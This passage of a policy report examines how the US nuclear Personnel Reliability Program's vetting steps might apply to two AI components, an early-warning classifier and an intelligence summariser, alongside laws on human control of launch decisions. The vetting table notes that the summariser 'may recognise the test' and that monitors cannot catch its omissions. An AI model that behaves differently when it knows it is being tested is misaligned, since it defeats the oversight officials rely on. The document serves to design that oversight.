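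The same report recommends that evaluators test the whole team of people and AI in realistic conditions, rather than the model alone. This is difficult because A's mistakes are rare. Suppose A mislabels 1 per cent of events. If officers catch nine in ten of its mistakes, the team gets one event in 1,000 wrong, and if they catch only half, it gets five in 1,000 wrong. To see how officers handle 30 of A's mistakes, testers would need about 3,000 scenarios, which would take one officer three working years at four a day. Testers could plant extra mistakes to save time, but officers who see one wrong label in ten will trust A less than they would in service, and will catch more of its mistakes.

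### Law and policy on nuclear decisions

US policy is clearest about the launch decision. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Lin quotes, commits the US to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In December 2024 Congress put a related statement of policy into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the president's nuclear decisions requires positive human action. The statement does not set a test that a component has to pass.

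Both A and B could satisfy these rules. The word "informing" seems to cover them, since A's warning label and B's intelligence summary could both reach a president. But an officer reads the label and a commander reads the summary, so both have a human in the loop. Lin points out that even a fully automated chain from the sensors to a confident recommendation would technically qualify if a president made the final decision. The president would have no other information by which to judge the recommendation.

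The department has more detailed rules for autonomous weapons. The January 2023 edition of its Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous verification, realistic testing and, for many new systems, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. A system that changes, for instance through machine learning, must be tested again. The directive governs weapons, and A and B don't select targets or fire on them, but its rule on repeat testing would suit both.

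There was less guidance for components like these. Participants in the Federation's 2025 workshop knew of no agreed US criteria for deciding where AI may enter NC3. The Federation's 2026 report still called on the government to establish tightly defined roles for decision-support tools and a testing regime made for nuclear uses.

Other nuclear powers have also made promises about the launch decision. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both stressed the need for human control, "instead of AI", over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China's account as quoted by Lin. Britain and France have made their own commitments. Of the five long-established nuclear powers, only Russia has no commitment on Lin's list. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself, so either country could automate its early warning and intelligence summaries without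 breaking it.

Lin doubts that states could go much further by treaty, because they couldn't verify compliance. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't tell what a computer does without seeing its code, and a determined cheat could disguise the code. Comparing hashes would confirm that a computer holds an approved file, but only for the computers a country chose to show.

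### The PRP steps applied to both components

The table applies the steps of the PRP to the two components. "Carries over" means that officials could apply the step much as they do now, and "different test" means that the step's purpose still applies but its method doesn't.

| PRP step | Result | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the post by what its holder could do | Carries over | Depends on what a label can set off | Depends on who reads the summaries, and when |
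| Background investigation | Different test | Owners trace the data, the random numbers and the people involved | The same, but a supplier's records may be incomplete |
| Medical review | Different test | Engineers measure the effects of noise and overload, and look for shortcuts | Researchers can monitor internal patterns, but none is known to predict omissions |
| Interview | No counterpart for A | It can't answer questions | It can answer, but may recognise the test |
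| Drug testing | Different test | A hash check shows whether anyone has altered the file | The check must also cover its instructions and search program |
| Proof of skill | Different test | Millions of recorded and simulated events | A few hundred summaries that analysts check |
| Allegiance and attitude | No counterpart | Owners guard the file against theft | Owners also guard its instructions |
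| The certifying official's decision | Carries over | A named official answers for each version | The same |
| Continuous evaluation | Different test | Monthly runs on new recordings | Analysts check samples of its daily work |
| Reporting one's own problems | No counterpart for A | A separate monitor has to do it | Confessions miss mistakes that B doesn't recognise |
| Suspension and removal | Carries over | Officers read the raw data | Analysts write the summaries |
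| Return after treatment | Different test | The repaired version repeats the automatic tests | No test yet confirms that a fault has gone |
| Move to another post | Carries over | A new sensor or role needs a new decision | So does a move from briefings to crisis work |

The vetting steps that carry over to learned components set out an official's powers and duties, such as grading a post or removing its holder. Nearly all the steps that examine the candidate need a new method, and for a few no method exists. The Defense Department could therefore adopt the first group without waiting for better science. It could name an official for each version, limit each approval to one job, and let the official refuse a component on suspicion alone. For A, the official would have usable evidence about false alarms and weak evidence about missed launches. The official could reasonably approve B for routine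 briefings that analysts check, and refuse it for anything a commander might have to act on within the hour.

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expects that the PRP will also have to widen its scope as AI systems spread into nuclear command and control. In an essay printed with the Federation's 2026 report, he points to public cases in which people's behaviour changed after they dealt with such systems. A certifying official might need to ask whether an officer has stopped checking A's labels, a question none of the nine suitability factors covers directly.

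Lin would also use AI within the PRP to sift the mass of information about its members and flag items for a person to review. This use meets his condition about time for review, but its value is limited because dangerous people are rare. If ten of the 66,510 people in the programme in 1990 were dangerous, and a component flagged all ten along with 1 per cent of everyone else, officials would have to look into 675 people to find those ten.
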